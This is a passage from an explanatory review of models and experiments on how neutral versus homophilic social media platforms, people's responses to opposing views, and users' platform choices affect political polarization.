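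In the switching version, everyone alternates between several rounds on the first platform and one round on the second. Two platforms that would each produce agreement on their own can fail to do so when people alternate between them. In one example, five people change platforms after every round. On the second platform, Ana listens only to Eva, who has just copied Dan on the first, and Dan listens only to Carl, who has just copied Ana. Ana and Dan therefore swap opinions in every cycle, forever, and the other three keep changing with them.

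This is more a curiosity than a warning, because it requires that everyone switches at the same moment and that nobody gives any weight to their own earlier opinion. Otherwise, Shiu and Naghizadeh find that switching can help people reach agreement, because one platform may supply connections the other lacks. They tested both versions on 72 high-school students, using their Facebook friendships and records of time spent face to face. They picked the students so that face-to-face contact alone would not lead to agreement, and found that adding Facebook did. The ties were real but the opinions were random numbers, so the test shows what such a network allows, not how the students would influence each other.

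Whether a small amount of time on a neutral platform is enough to end a split depends less on the platforms than on how people respond to those who agree with them. Any amount is eventually enough if people average their opinions, but if those who agree reinforce each other's views, people must spend most of their time on the neutral platform, and everyone may end up on one side.

### Popular accounts on an "explore" page

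*Popularity-driven interactions in multilayer bounded-confidence opinion dynamics* (De Bruyn and Rocha, 2026) uses a bounded confidence model to study a feature that many apps have, a page of posts from people the user doesn't follow. The 1,000 simulated users have about ten friends each. At each step, an active user meets either a friend or, with a fixed probability, someone from this "explore" layer. If their opinions differ by no more than the confidence bound ε, the active user moves halfway towards the other person's opinion, which doesn't change.

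When the explore layer picked people at random, it behaved like a neutral platform, and populations split into fewer clusters of opinion. Most of this reduction appeared when only a small share of meetings happened in that layer. Without the explore layer, tightly knit friendship networks had produced the most clusters, but even a little random contact removed most of the difference between network structures.

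De Bruyn and Rocha then made the explore layer favour popular users. Each user's chance of being picked is proportional to a popularity score, which rises by one with every pick. This alone made little difference, because popularity stayed fairly even. So they added viral events, in which one user gains many points at once. Popular users are more likely to go viral.

With 800 points per event and an event at every step, a few users came to dominate the explore layer. If half of all meetings happen there, about 250 users pick someone from it in each step, so the viral event accounts for roughly three quarters of all new popularity. The most popular users then pulled others towards their own opinions. People whose opinions were too far away to be drawn in, or who were drawn to another popular user, formed a second camp. Two lasting camps could now appear at values of ε that would have led to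 agreement if the explore layer were random, or even if there were none.

This effect grew with the time people spent on the explore layer. When 10 percent of meetings took place there, the results stayed close to those for random contact. At 50 percent, the popular users could sustain a split, and at 90 percent they did so over a wider range of ε. More time on the explore layer can thus help create a split, whereas in Somazzi and colleagues' model more time on the neutral platform can only weaken one.

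The explore layer takes no account of opinion, so it counts as a neutral platform. But random contact ends splits because each person hears from a representative sample of everyone, and a page that shows everyone the same few stars doesn't provide that. Real feeds can also be concentrated on a few people, as Musk's prominence in the 2023 Twitter data shows.

De Bruyn and Rocha warn against applying their results directly to real platforms. Their simulated users are all alike apart from popularity, and the explore layer does not use similarity, which real recommendations usually take into account. Users in the model also become popular by luck, whereas on a real platform what they say affects their popularity. If provocative accounts gain the most attention, the popular accounts on a real explore page would probably hold stronger opinions than those in the model, and people might react against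 them instead of moving towards them or ignoring them.

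## How people respond to opposing views

In almost all of the models so far, contact with an opponent either moves people towards the other side or has no effect on them. Under that assumption, time on a neutral platform can weaken a split. If opposing views push people away instead, time on a neutral platform would drive the two sides further apart. Researchers call it backfire when showing people the other side to moderate their views makes those views more extreme.

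### Attraction, indifference and repulsion

Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1 and Ines is at 0.5. For 0.1 units of model time, she gives 60 percent of her attention to posts by Tom, who is at −0.5. She could respond in three ways.

- Attraction: she moves towards Tom in proportion to the distance between them. The distance is 1, so she moves by 0.6 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.06 and ends at 0.44.
- Indifference: she stays at 0.5.
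- Repulsion: she moves away from him. If repulsion is 0.4 times as strong as attraction, she moves by 0.024 and ends at 0.524.

If Tom reads her posts and responds in the same way, the gap between them shrinks to 0.88 under attraction, stays at 1 under indifference and grows to about 1.05 under repulsion.

The same person can also respond differently to different authors. According to social judgment theory in psychology, views close to our own attract us, views somewhat further away leave us unmoved, and distant views repel us. The bounded confidence models included this attraction and indifference but left out repulsion.

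### One platform, with and without repulsion

Araújo (2026), in *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, published in August, included all three responses. The simulated users wander at random over a map and influence people near them. They also have a feed that shows them ten accounts at a time. Apart from a little random noise, a user's opinion changes at the rate

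dxᵢ/dt = (1 − λ) × (average pull of people nearby) + λ × (average of F over the ten accounts)

The pull of people nearby comes only from those whose opinions are within 0.3 of the user's own. F is the response to an account with opinion xⱼ:

- F = xⱼ − xᵢ if the two opinions are less than 0.3 apart
- F = 0 if they are between 0.3 and 0.9 apart
- F = −0.4 (xⱼ − xᵢ) if they are 0.9 or more apart

λ is the attention share, the fraction of a user's attention that goes to the platform. It isn't the same as the time share ρ, because it divides attention between one platform and life offline rather than between two platforms. In both cases, though, the total is fixed.

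The platform keeps replacing accounts in the feed. The chance that it picks an author at opinion distance Δ is proportional to E(Δ), and Araújo compared three versions of E. A neutral platform has E = 1. A platform that favours similar opinions has E = e^(−4Δ), so it is homophilic, though the formula differs from the one with β. A platform that favours controversy has E = e^(−(Δ − 0.8)²/0.08), which is highest for authors 0.8 away from the user. (Some accounts also have much more influence than others, and the platform picks them more often.)

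Araújo first ran the model without repulsion. When users moved around slowly and had no platform, about seven separate clusters of opinion survived. Random links to people anywhere on the map reduced this to between three and four once users gave those links 20 to 30 percent of their attention, and more attention made no further difference. So a platform that ignored opinion removed much of the fragmentation, but not everyone came to agree, because people whose opinions were more than 0.3 apart still ignored each other. With a feed that favoured similar opinions, the fragmentation remained and users saw hardly any disagreement.

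When users were repelled by opposing views, the neutral platform produced the most polarization. Polarization here is the variance of opinions, which can't exceed 1 on this scale. Araújo simulated 200 users for 80 units of time with an attention share of 0.6, and averaged 24 runs.

| Platform | Final polarization | Average strength of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Favours controversy | 0.89 | 0.95 |
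| Favours similar opinions | 0.66 | 0.79 |

The neutral platform split the population almost completely without creating echo chambers, since each user's feed still contained both sides. In this model, contact with opposing views moves the two camps further apart.

A version with two equal camps shows why. People with similar opinions first merge into camps at about +0.6 and −0.6. These are 1.2 apart, which is beyond 0.9, so posts from the other camp repel and nothing pulls the camps back together. If p is the share of the feed that comes from the other camp, a camp at distance y from zero moves outwards at the rate

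dy/dt = 2 × λ × 0.4 × p × y, where p = E(2y) / (E(0) + E(2y))

On the neutral platform, half the feed comes from opponents (p = 0.5). At λ = 0.6 and y = 0.6, the camps move outwards at 0.144 per unit of time and reach the ends of the scale after about two units. On the platform that favours similar opinions, p is 0.008, the camps move at 0.002, and they would take about 850 units to reach the ends. Strong homophily therefore only delays the split. On the platform that favours controversy, the camps at first move twice as fast as on the neutral one because almost the whole feed comes from opponents. But once the camps are more than 1.6 apart, less of the feed comes from opponents than on the neutral platform, and the camps slow down sharply.

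Araújo's formula also reverses the earlier conclusion about time shares. In Somazzi and colleagues' model, a split ends if people spend enough time on the neutral platform. Here, the neutral platform had nearly maximum polarization at an attention share of only 5 to 10 percent, and under the formula, the necessary share is 1.6 percent, about a minute in every hour.

Araújo's model covers only one platform, but the formula extends to the two that Ines uses. If everyone spends two thirds of their online time on the neutral platform, as she does, p is (2/3) × 0.5 + (1/3) × 0.008, or about 0.34. The camps would then move apart about forty times as fast as they would if everyone used only the homophilic platform.

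The order of the three platforms stayed the same under most of the changes Araújo tried, including populations of up to 1,600, equal influence for all accounts, and different strengths of repulsion. When repulsion began only at a distance of 1.3, all three platforms polarized less, and those favouring controversy and similarity were hard to tell apart. When accounts were replaced five times more slowly, the platform favouring similar opinions ended at 0.87 instead of 0.66, because the few opponents who appeared in the feed stayed there longer.

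The model does not show that people behave this way, because Araújo did not fit it to data. Araújo calls repulsion a contested mechanism and cites evidence on both sides. The supporting study is about adolescents' taste in clothes, which is very different from opinions on immigration policy. The opposing evidence comes from controlled laboratory experiments in which people rarely moved away from views they disliked. The same neutral platform reduces or increases polarization depending on how people respond, so experiments are needed to determine which response is more realistic.

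### Following the other side on Twitter and Facebook

The best-known evidence for repulsion comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. In October 2017 they surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random subset $11 to follow a bot (an automated account) for a month. Participants did not know in advance what the bot would post. Each day it retweeted 24 messages from politicians, commentators, news organizations and campaign groups on the other side, and weekly quizzes, with extra pay, checked that participants were reading them.

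Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy opinions, compared with Republicans who did not. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore found a backfire effect only among Republicans.

Bail and colleagues also reported larger effects for Republicans who complied more fully: 0.19 points for those who followed the bot throughout, 0.31 for those who answered some of the quiz questions, and 0.60 for the 53 who answered all of them. Much of this increase comes from the calculation and is not evidence that more exposure causes more backfire. The method assumes that the offer affected only the people who complied, so it divides the same overall effect, 0.12 points, by a smaller share of people at each level. For example, 38 percent answered some of the questions,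 and 0.12 divided by 0.38 is about 0.31. The safest figure is 0.12, about a tenth of a standard deviation.

Bail and colleagues could not determine why the Republicans became more conservative. The bots retweeted prominent political figures, who tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters, so participants may have been reacting against elites. Simply reading more about politics may also have strengthened their views.

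In *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), Levy tried a milder change on Facebook. In early 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 Americans and randomly offered them subscriptions to liberal news outlets, conservative ones, or none. About half of those with an offer accepted at least one outlet, and Facebook then showed its posts in their feeds as usual. Levy paid nobody to read them. The subscriptions changed which news sites people visited, but in a follow-up survey of 17,635 participants, Levy found no evidence that the outlets' politics changed people's opinions.

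Feelings did change a little. According to Levy's slides from 2020, people offered opposing outlets ended up 0.58 points less polarized on the feeling thermometer than people offered outlets on their own side. If the whole effect came from those who subscribed, the difference among them was 0.96 points. American affective polarization rose by 3.8 to 10.5 points between 1996 and 2016, according to the same slides. Comparing the two offers can't show how much of the difference arose because opposing news reduced polarization and how much because like-minded news increased it.

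Opposing outlets may have to be extreme to cause repulsion. Another team tested this by asking American liberals to read political articles on Breitbart, The American Spectator and The Blaze, and conservatives to read Mother Jones, Democracy Now and The Nation. Participants read an article and wrote a short reaction every other day for twelve days. The researchers chose these sites because they are among the most extreme on each side, and expected strong partisans in particular to react against them.

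The final survey covered 505 readers and 279 people in a control group. Views on the economy, climate change, guns, immigration and Donald Trump did not become more extreme, even among strong partisans. On a few of these issues, readers became slightly colder towards people who disagreed with them, but the differences were no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The readers' comments suggest an explanation. For five of the six sites, more than half of the reactions were neutral or positive, and fewer than one in ten used uncivil language. On average, readers rated the sites near the middle of a seven-point scale of extremity, and they had chosen the articles themselves. Media researchers put these sites at the ends of the political spectrum, but a liberal who picks a Spectator article about war veterans may not feel very far from its author. Many of the articles may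 have fallen within what Araújo calls the zone of indifference.

### A month of CNN

Reading a few tweets a day or six articles in twelve days changes only a small part of a person's media diet. Broockman and Kalla (2025) changed a much larger part in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They ran the experiment in 2020 and presented early results in 2022. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find people who watched a lot of Fox News, the main conservative cable channel in the United States, and very little CNN. According to CJR (2022), the roughly 800 participants reported watching about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92 percent were Republicans.

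Broockman and Kalla paid more than 300 Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN during September 2020. Participants watched for an average of nearly six hours a week, and regular quizzes checked that they were paying attention. The researchers told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that participants answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly on average. The payments also reduced the time participants spent on Fox, so the experiment changed their time shares much as the two-platform models do.

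The CNN viewers moved towards the other side. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine, they were 7 percentage points more likely than the control group to support voting by mail, and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. Broockman and Kalla told Picot that viewers' ratings of Trump fell by 3 points on a feeling thermometer. They also became more doubtful that Fox would report anything bad about Trump. But they didn't change their party or their vote for president, and their opinion of CNN stayed the same.

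Broockman and Kalla attribute these changes to what each channel leaves out. In that month, CNN spent more time than Fox on the pandemic, and Fox spent more on racial protests. Regular Fox viewers who watched CNN therefore learned things their usual channel had hardly mentioned. This is a kind of attraction that works through information. Viewers can find a report persuasive without liking the channel or feeling closer to Democrats. If that is right, a second platform helps more when it carries news the first one omits than when it presents the other side of the same disputes.

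Most viewers went back to Fox, and many of the effects appear to have faded, although the Yale Alumni Magazine describes the later data as inconclusive. In the two-camp version of Somazzi and colleagues' model, the effect also fades when one person changes her media diet for a month, because everyone around her keeps the same views. Experiments on a few hundred people can show how individuals respond, but not whether a whole population would tip into a new state if everyone changed their media diet together.

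### Newer trials

Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial in Türkiye, where the government influences much of the press. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposure to Discordant Media on Political Polarization in Turkey*, 3,851 adults took part in 2021. A phone app showed them three prominent political headlines once a week for seven months. Participants read more from the outlets the researchers assigned to them, whichever side those outlets were on.

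Opinions became more moderate overall, though unevenly. People assigned to pro-government media came to rate the ruling party more highly and were more likely to say they would vote for it, and these effects lasted. An earlier draft of the paper reported a short-term backlash, a reason not to judge such experiments by their first few weeks. DRG Links' *Media and Polarization* reports that the gap in political opinion narrowed in the long run but affective polarization did not decrease.

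This is the reverse of Levy's result, in which feelings changed slightly and opinions did not. The difference may come from the amount of exposure, since seven months of headlines is more than a subscription that people can scroll past, or from the country, since readers in Türkiye may have had more to learn from unfamiliar outlets. In a country where one side controls much of the media, moderation can also mean that opposition supporters move towards the government, which not everybody would consider a success.

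Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) studied conversation instead of news in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. In September 2025, they had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. They randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and separately to agree or disagree with the participant. Party and agreement go together in ordinary life, which makes it hard to tell whether people dislike an argument or the person making it.

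In a study by Kim and colleagues, affective polarization averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. Compared with talking to an ally who agreed, talking to an opponent who agreed left it 5.3 points lower, mostly because participants felt warmer towards the other party. Talking to an ally who disagreed left it 3.1 points lower than the same baseline, but because participants felt colder towards their own party.

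The most relevant case for a neutral platform is an opponent who disagrees. Affective polarization was also 3 points lower in this case, but the effect disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. Polarization did not rise in either analysis. Kim and colleagues suggest that telling the chatbot to stay civil may explain part of the improvement. Participants' own positions on the issue did not change in any of the conversations, and nearly all the differences in feeling had disappeared at least a month later.

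Reductions in partisan hostility typically fade. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) combined 77 treatments from 25 studies of ways to reduce hostility between American partisans. The treatments lowered hostility by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks. Because the treatments varied widely, this average is not an estimate for opposing news in particular, but the decay suggests that a single pleasant encounter with the other side won't keep people friendly for long.

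### Which response is most common

Reviews of contact with opposing views give mixed results, partly because the studies differ widely in method. At a conference in 2024, Biying Wu-Ouyang presented an unfinished review of 63 studies. Bruns (2024) reported in *Reviewing the Evidence on Cross-Cutting Exposure and (De)polarisation* that 31 percent of the studies found that contact reduced polarization and 42 percent found no direct effect. Most of the favourable results came from surveys taken at a single point in time. Such surveys can't show whether contact makes people moderate or moderate people seek more contact. Experiments and surveys that followed the same people over time were more common among the studies that found no direct effect.

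van Eck, Meyer and Brüggemann (2026), in *What to do about polarization*, reviewed the evidence for advice on reducing polarization and found that most research is about polarization itself, with much less on how to reduce it. The evidence in *What to do about polarization* supports both claims about opposing views, that they increase polarization and that they reduce it, depending on conditions.

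In the experiments that changed people's news sources, the usual response on policy opinions looks like indifference, with some attraction when people receive a lot of news they would otherwise have missed. Repulsion appeared clearly in Bail and colleagues' experiment, but only among Republicans. The study of extreme sites found no repulsion among strong partisans of either side, and the Fox viewers, who were overwhelmingly Republican, moved toward the opposing view. Party alone therefore can't explain repulsion. The kind of source may matter more, since the Republicans who moved away were reading tweets from liberal elites, while the Fox viewers were watching hours of news coverage.

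These results fit poorly with a rule in which distance alone decides the response, because under that rule the most extreme sites should have caused the most repulsion. Kim and colleagues' experiment also shows that people respond to someone's party as well as to their opinions. Some hostility comes from unfamiliarity. Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, found that people have hostile views of the other side's news sources even though they rarely encounter them, and argue that contact can improve those views if it corrects mistaken stereotypes.

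Even so, the evidence doesn't rule out Araújo's result, because rare repulsion can still matter if nothing opposes it. Suppose only 5 percent of posts from opponents repel and the other 95 percent have no effect. Under Araújo's formula, the camps on a neutral platform then separate twenty times more slowly, but they still reach the ends of the scale after about 43 units of time. If the other 95 percent attract, an attraction of about 2 percent of full strength is enough to cancel the repulsion. The outcome for a whole population therefore depends on the balance between effects that are each too small for most experiments to detect.

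The experiments also provide little evidence about people who refuse to take part. Broockman and Kalla chose participants only from Fox viewers who were willing to watch CNN for pay. In *Breaking the Bubble*, Blattner and Rasocha (2025) found that the most hostile partisans in Brazil avoid talking to the other side. If these partisans would respond with repulsion, studies of paid volunteers would underestimate the risk of exposure to opposing views. But their avoidance also makes them less likely to seek out opponents on a second platform by themselves.

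The largest gap in this evidence concerns hostile posts. The experiments used news articles, television, headlines and polite chatbots. The bots' tweets were a random sample of what political accounts post, whereas engagement-based ranking can pick out the most provoking ones. Users in Milli and colleagues' study said that the political tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking made them feel worse about the other side, so repulsion in feelings seems more likely when the content is hostile. It is less clear whether this also applies to opinions, and experiments that re-rank real feeds are better suited to finding out. For Ines, forty minutes of news from a source she doesn't usually see would probably do no harm and might moderate her views slightly. If she spent that time reading strangers' insults about people who think as she does, she could well come to dislike the other side more, even if her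 view of immigration stayed the same.

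## What happens when users choose their platforms

The calculations so far treat Ines's forty minutes on the neutral platform as fixed. But people drop apps that bore or annoy them, and when enough people on one side leave an app, it changes for those who stay. A neutral platform can weaken a split only if both sides keep using it.

### Choosing a mix of near and distant opinions

In another version of their model, Somazzi and colleagues let users divide their own time. They drew on a psychological theory that people want both to fit in and to differ. Each user wants a fraction φ of their contacts to have distant opinions, which here means more than 2 away from their own. If f is the fraction they actually get, their satisfaction is

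U = −(f − φ)²

The highest possible value is 0, and too much disagreement is as bad as too little.

Every 100 steps, users revise how they split their time between platforms. Suppose Ines wants a fraction φ = 0.2 of the people who reach her to have distant opinions, and has split her time equally between a platform with β = 1 and one with β = 2. Over the last 100 steps, 30 people reached her on each platform. Of these, 12 had distant opinions on the β = 1 platform and 3 on the β = 2 platform. The actual fraction f is 15/60 = 0.25, and her satisfaction is −(0.25 − 0.2)² = −0.0025.

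Ines then assumes that each platform will keep giving her the same contacts per minute. If she spends a share ρ of her time on the β = 1 platform, she expects f = 0.4ρ + 0.1(1 − ρ). This equals 0.2 at ρ = 1/3, so she cuts her time there from a half to a third. Her forecast may be wrong because everyone else revises at the same moment, but she can correct it 100 steps later. Opinions change more slowly, and one that nobody reinforces fades by only about 10 percent between two revisions.

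Somazzi and colleagues compared pairs of platforms with the best single one, keeping K and c at 3. When everyone wanted φ = 0.2, the best single platform had β = 3. Two platforms with β = 1 and β = 2 raised average satisfaction by about 40 percent and left the spread of opinions almost unchanged. Satisfaction is based on the squared gap between the mix people want and the mix they get, so if the squared gap shrinks by 40 percent, the typical gap shrinks by only about 23 percent.

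Satisfaction rose because moderate and extreme users tended to use different platforms. The most active users, who also hold the most extreme opinions, spent almost all their time on the β = 2 platform, while the others spent about 30 percent of theirs there. Everyone had the same φ, so differences in taste can't explain this. The reason is probably that almost everybody is distant from someone with an extreme opinion. For a user at +10, even someone on the same side at +1.8 counts as distant, so she can reach a mix of one in five only by finding the few people as extreme as she is. Someone at +9 is about 8 times as likely to reach her as someone at +1.8 when β = 1, and 67 times as likely when β = 2.

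According to Somazzi and colleagues, moderates who hear less from extreme users become less extreme, and this kept the spread of opinions from growing. The extreme users are few, but they post a lot. With the activity values in the simulations, the most active 7 percent of users write about 44 percent of the posts.

However, an unchanged spread still means a divided population. With one platform at β = 3, the two camps are far apart, and they stay about as far apart with two. The comparison also excluded every pair with a neutral platform because those simulations ended in one-sided radicalization, which Somazzi and colleagues consider highly undesirable in a democracy.

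The result also depends on φ. When users wanted only 10 percent of their contacts to be distant, strongly homophilic platforms satisfied them best, and polarization rose. Nobody seems to have measured φ, and Somazzi and colleagues call for surveys or experiments to measure it. The 90 to 10 split in the political accounts that Twitter users followed is closer to the case where polarization rises, but that split doesn't count replies to opponents.

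People with a mild taste for debate (φ = 0.2) would use a neutral platform, but for much less time than it takes to end a split. Suppose Ines has this preference and counts the whole other camp as distant. If the homophilic platform gives her 10 percent of her contacts from the other camp and the neutral one 50 percent, she would spend a quarter of her time on the neutral platform. In the two-camp version of the model, if people influence each other equally on both platforms, the split ends only when everyone spends about 74 percent of their time on the neutral one. They would choose to do that only if they wanted about 40 percent of their contacts to be opponents.

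### A trap nobody wants

Even people who would like an evenly mixed platform may not end up on one. *The social dilemma of online segregation* (Banisch, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) models users who have fixed opinions and decide only where to express them. Each user belongs to one of two equal sides. In each round, every user picks one of several platforms or stays away and gains nothing. The platforms have no ranking or friend suggestions, so they differ only in who uses them.

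A platform's average opinion, O, runs from −1 to 1. A user gets approval equal to O if they are on the positive side and −O if they are on the negative side. They also value diversity, which is 1 − |O|, so it is highest on an evenly mixed platform. The total reward is

reward = (1 − μ) × approval + μ × diversity

where μ is the weight users put on diversity. On an evenly mixed platform, approval is 0 and diversity is 1, so everyone gets μ. On a platform with only their own side, approval is 1 and diversity is 0, so everyone gets 1 − μ. If μ is above 0.5, everyone is better off on a mixed platform.

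A single user can't create a platform that both sides use. If the two sides are on separate platforms and only Ines switches, she finds no diversity there apart from herself and meets full disapproval, so her payoff is −(1 − μ). At μ = 0.7, switching would lower her payoff from 0.3 to −0.3, although everyone could get 0.7 if both sides used the same platform.

The reward formula also gives the number of people who would have to switch platforms together. Each member of a minority that makes up a share s of a platform gets 2s − (1 − μ), which is more than they would get by staying on their original platform only if s is above 1 − μ. In the table, the two sides have 250 people each and start on separate platforms.

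| μ | Segregated platform | Evenly mixed platform | One user who crosses alone | Number who must cross together to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 167 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 108 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 63 |

If 108 people crossed to another platform at μ = 0.7, they would gain almost nothing, while the reward of the 250 people already there would rise from 0.30 to 0.54. Banisch and colleagues call this a social dilemma because most of the benefit of crossing goes to others.

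The two groups on a mixed platform can also separate without any outside cause. At μ = 0.6, everyone on an evenly mixed platform gets 0.6. If the mix shifts to 55–45, the majority gets 0.58 and the minority 0.50. The minority then has more reason to leave, and when some of them do, the mix becomes even more uneven.

### When segregation lasts

Each user in the model keeps an estimate of the reward from each platform. After a visit, the user moves that platform's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward received. If Ines expected 0.3 and got 0.7, her new estimate is 0.34. Users mostly pick the platform with the highest estimate but sometimes try another.

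Banisch and colleagues worked out the stable outcomes for two platforms with a simplified set of equations:

- Below μ = 0.5, people are happiest among their own side, and they end up there.
- Between 0.5 and 0.64, everyone would prefer a mixed platform, but segregation is still the only stable outcome.
- Between 0.64 and 0.79, both segregation and a mixed platform are stable, so the outcome depends on chance and on how things start.
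- Between 0.79 and 0.875, only the mixed outcome is stable. Nearly everyone uses one large platform, and the other is small and one-sided.
- Above 0.875, users stop preferring one platform to another, and both are mixed.

The equations assume that users also learn what they would have earned on the platform they didn't choose. The full simulations drop that assumption. With 1,000 users and five platforms, segregation lasted until μ was about 0.76, and an established mixed platform broke up when μ fell below about 0.6, close to the equations' values of 0.79 and 0.64. Between these thresholds, chance has a large effect on the outcome. In one run of 500 users at μ = 0.7, the platforms segregated and users averaged a reward of about 0.3. In another run with identical settings, a single mixed platform attracted more than 80 percent of the activity, and its users earned close to 0.7.

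Segregation ends at μ = 0.79, even though a user who crosses alone at μ = 0.8 still loses, because people occasionally try other platforms. If both sides happen to lean slightly towards the same platform, it becomes more balanced and the other more one-sided, and the difference in reward draws more people to the balanced one. According to the equations, users on segregated platforms visit the other side's platform about 1 percent of the time at μ = 0.7, too rarely for this shift to take hold. Near 0.79 they visit it about 5 percent of the time, which is enough.

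Whether users stay segregated depends on how closely they follow their platform ratings as well as on their tastes. In the main simulations, users are about 120 times as likely to pick a platform they rate at 0.3 as one they rate at −0.3. If they were only 11 times as likely, segregation would break down at a lower μ.

There is some evidence that people do get caught in traps like this. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) reports that students would need an average of US$59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, but would pay US$28 to have it switched off for everyone. The students therefore seem reluctant to leave in large part because others stay. Their answers are about quitting an app, though, so they don't show that people want more political diversity than they get.

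Segregation may not require a wish for approval. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025) describes a model, based on Thomas Schelling's work on segregated neighbourhoods, in which online communities become completely one-sided even though users don't prefer similar people and no algorithm filters what they see.

All the platforms in Banisch and colleagues' model are neutral (β = 0), but they can still turn into echo platforms. This weakens the assumption in the earlier calculations that half of the people Ines meets on a neutral platform are opponents. If her side makes up nine tenths of her contacts on both platforms, and people influence each other equally on both, then how she and everyone else divide their time doesn't affect the split. Real platforms also differ in their politics. *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation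 in the Social Media Ecosystem* (2026) reports that six large platforms kept distinct leanings, from strongly left to strongly right, across the 2020 and 2024 US elections.

The model leaves out several things that affect which platforms people choose. Users have no friends on any platform, so they lose no contacts by leaving, and a platform doesn't become more useful as more people join. Banisch and colleagues acknowledge both points. Friends would probably make any arrangement harder to leave, whether it is mixed or segregated. All users also have the same μ, and the reward formula makes them want either an even mix or only their own side, so the model doesn't include anyone who would like one opponent in five contacts, as in the Somazzi example.

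### Starting a new platform

Banisch and colleagues also tested the effect of adding a fifth platform, which users had no opinion about, to four segregated ones. With this change alone, the population escaped segregation at a μ about 0.1 lower. The new platform helps because people try it without expecting disapproval.

They then tested six ways of giving users of the new platform an extra reward of 0.05. Rewarding everyone on the platform lowered the threshold by only about 0.02 more. Rewarding only users on whichever side was in the minority there lowered it by 0.08. The cheapest effective scheme, which rewarded the minority only when the imbalance was clear, lowered it by 0.05 for about a tenth of the cost of similar schemes.

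The extra reward offsets the minority's disadvantage. At μ = 0.6, a reward of 0.05 is enough to do this until the split reaches about 53–47. If the minority's reward is permanent, a mixed platform becomes stable once μ exceeds 0.5.

A company might not have to pay users, since Banisch and colleagues suggest points or visible recognition instead. But the model doesn't show whether points are worth 0.05 to a real person, and people might resent a platform that rewards them for being outnumbered. The proposal also needs a company willing to run such a platform, and the model leaves out companies' motives.

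### When companies respond to users' choices

Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms*, studied those motives. Their model has a dominant incumbent platform and a weaker entrant. Each chooses what share of its feed is harmful content, which keeps people on the platform longer but makes them worse off. Naive users ignore the harm when they choose a platform, and aware users take it into account. In the main model, each user joins at most one platform.

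The companies earn more when users stay longer, so they want to show as much harmful content as they can without losing too many aware users. In the paper's numerical example, a user's wellbeing on the incumbent is 10 − 15h + h², where h is the share of content that is harmful and a wellbeing of 0 is as good as not joining. The table shows the results.

| Situation | Harmful share on the incumbent | Users' wellbeing | Aware users needed |
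|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, everyone joins | 70% | 0 | at least 7.5% |
| Weak entrant, everyone joins the incumbent | 61% | 1.25 | at least 10% |
| Stronger entrant, everyone joins the incumbent | 46% | 3.25 | at least 13% |
| Naive users on the incumbent, aware users on the entrant | 100% | −4 for naive users, 0 for aware users | at most 7.5% |
| Two equally good platforms | 0 | 10 | at least 62.5% |

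In the second and third rows, nobody uses the entrant, but the threat of aware users switching to it restrains the incumbent. A stronger entrant is a bigger threat, so everyone gains.

If the two groups of users separate, the company with the naive users no longer has a reason to hold back, so it shows only harmful content. Aware users then can't move there, and the other company can show them harmful content until they are barely better off than with no platform. Banchio and colleagues prove that users are always worse off when some of them join the entrant than when they all join the incumbent. Rules that help small platforms compete, such as requiring large ones to let their users contact people on other platforms, can therefore benefit users until some start to move, and then hurt them.

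The best outcome in the table requires two equally good platforms and many aware users. Banchio and colleagues cite evidence that up to 60 percent of social media users have trouble controlling their use, which would leave only about 40 percent aware, less than the 62.5 percent needed in the example. This comparison is very rough because the example's numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The newer version of the paper, *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026), shows that the best outcome for users never occurs while one platform has an advantage.

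The people in this model have no opinions, so it can't predict polarization. It is still relevant if the harmful content includes hostile political posts, which Twitter's ranked feed favoured in 2023 although users did not prefer them. If people who dislike such posts moved to a calmer platform, the company they left would have less reason to limit the posts, and the people who stayed might see more of them. The move would then benefit Ines less than it appears to, because those who stayed would still vote and would include some of her relatives.

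### One platform at a time

Most models of competition between platforms assume that each user joins only one. Peitz and Sato (2025), in *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly*, make this assumption for users who value a platform more when others join it. Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2023), in *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities*, state that their users choose one platform instead of using Bluesky, Mastodon and Twitter at once. Their model needs some limit on attention, because otherwise users could join every platform they liked and the platforms wouldn't compete.

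*Misinformation Regulation in the Presence of Competition between Social Media Platforms* (Sasaki and Langbort, 2024) defends the assumption that each user uses only one platform. In its model, a dominant platform limits how often an influencer may lie, and the influencer can take some followers to a rival without rules. Users weigh their friends on each platform against the influencer's news. If people could use both platforms freely, the dominant one could set any rule without losing anyone. But Sasaki and Langbort argue that if people have limited time and don't value variety for its own sake, they will spend all their time on whichever platform benefits them more.

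Banchio and colleagues reach a similar result when they let users join both platforms. In their formula, a minute on one platform replaces a minute on the other, so nobody spends time on both.

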